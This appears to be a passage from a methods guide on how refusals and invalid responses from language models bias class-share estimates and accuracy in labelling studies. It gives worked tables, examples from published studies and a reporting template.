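When failures fall mostly on one class, as GPT-5's refusals did on hateful posts, dropping them biases the estimated class shares. In the worked example, suppose 260 of the 300 posts the model labelled Yes are truly Yes, and the model gave a different label to 40 other posts that are truly Yes. The 40 false positives and 40 false negatives cancel out, so the estimated share of Yes among the labelled posts is correct at 32.6%. The table shows what happens as the number of Yes posts among the 80 missing posts varies.

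| Yes posts among the 80 missing | True share of Yes | Estimate after dropping | Estimate after assigning No | Yes posts the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.5% | 32.6% | 30.0% | 260 of 305 (85%) |
| 26 (spread evenly) | 32.6% | 32.6% | 30.0% | 260 of 326 (80%) |
| 70 | 37.0% | 32.6% | 30.0% | 260 of 370 (70%) |

Conditional accuracy is 90.0% in every row, so it does not reveal the problem, but reading the 80 posts without labels by hand does. If readers find 70 Yes posts among them, the combined estimate is (300 + 70) / 1,000, or 37.0%.

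Responses without a label can also distort comparisons between groups. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the share of missing responses varied by model and by experimental condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no answer in most of the fracking conditions, while Claude 3 Haiku's missing responses were in different conditions. If a researcher drops those responses, an apparent effect of the condition may come partly from which answers are missing. Baumann and colleagues show how easily labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions, and missing labels can also lead to them.

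### Whether a refusal is better than a guess

Scoring a refusal the same as a wrong label may be unfair if somebody checks the refused cases. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted 113 images of bladder lesions into seven categories, which the researchers then grouped by whether the lesion needed a biopsy. Their main analysis counted invalid responses as wrong, and a second one excluded them.

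| Model | Valid responses | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 112 (99.1%) | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 113 (100%) | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 105 (92.9%) | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 113 (100%) | 65.5% | 65.5% |

GPT-4o ranks third under the strict treatment but first under the conditional one, where it is effectively tied with o3. Its accuracy at recognising malignant lesions also rose from 55.8% to 60%.

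Shih and colleagues argue that an invalid response may be a form of abstention, and that this could be safer than a guess because it prompts a doctor to look at the image. Their results give the argument some support. The published figures imply that six of GPT-4o's eight invalid responses were for lesions that needed no biopsy. GPT-4o wrongly indicated a biopsy for 23 of the 34 such lesions it did classify, so guesses on the other six would probably have led to more unnecessary biopsies. However, the numbers are small, and the other two lesions with invalid responses did need a biopsy.

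Counting every failure as an error avoids rewarding a model for avoiding difficult texts. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that excluding failures can inflate performance. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, counts invalid predictions as errors in its main results and reports the share of valid ones separately. This strict scoring also makes the comparison with a fixed-category classifier fair, but it should leave out failed requests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, counts missing responses as incorrect even when a connection error caused them, so its scores partly measure the reliability of the service.

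The better way to treat refusals depends on what happens to the refused texts. If nobody will review them, a refusal is a missing label, and strict accuracy is the right measure. If a person will review them, a refusal is better than a guess when the review costs less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the cost of the error. For example, if GPT-4o's guesses on lesions that need no biopsy are wrong 68% of the time, a refusal is worthwhile as long as the doctor's review costs less than 68% of the cost of an unnecessary biopsy. A model that refuses most texts would fail this test in practice, because people would have to label most of the texts themselves.

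### A reporting template

The entries below use the worked example, with 70 Yes posts among the 80 failures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Prefix rule after normalising, applied to the first completed response |
| First-attempt rate | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%, 95% Wilson interval 6.5% to 9.8%) |
| Rate by class | Yes posts: 70 of 370 (18.9%). All others: 10 of 630 (1.6%) |
| Treatment of failures | No retries. Two people labelled the 80 posts to estimate the share of Yes. Accuracy counts the failures as wrong |
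| Accuracy under two treatments | 82.8% with failures counted as wrong, 90.0% with failures dropped |
| Share of Yes under two treatments | 37.0% with the human labels, 32.6% with failures dropped |
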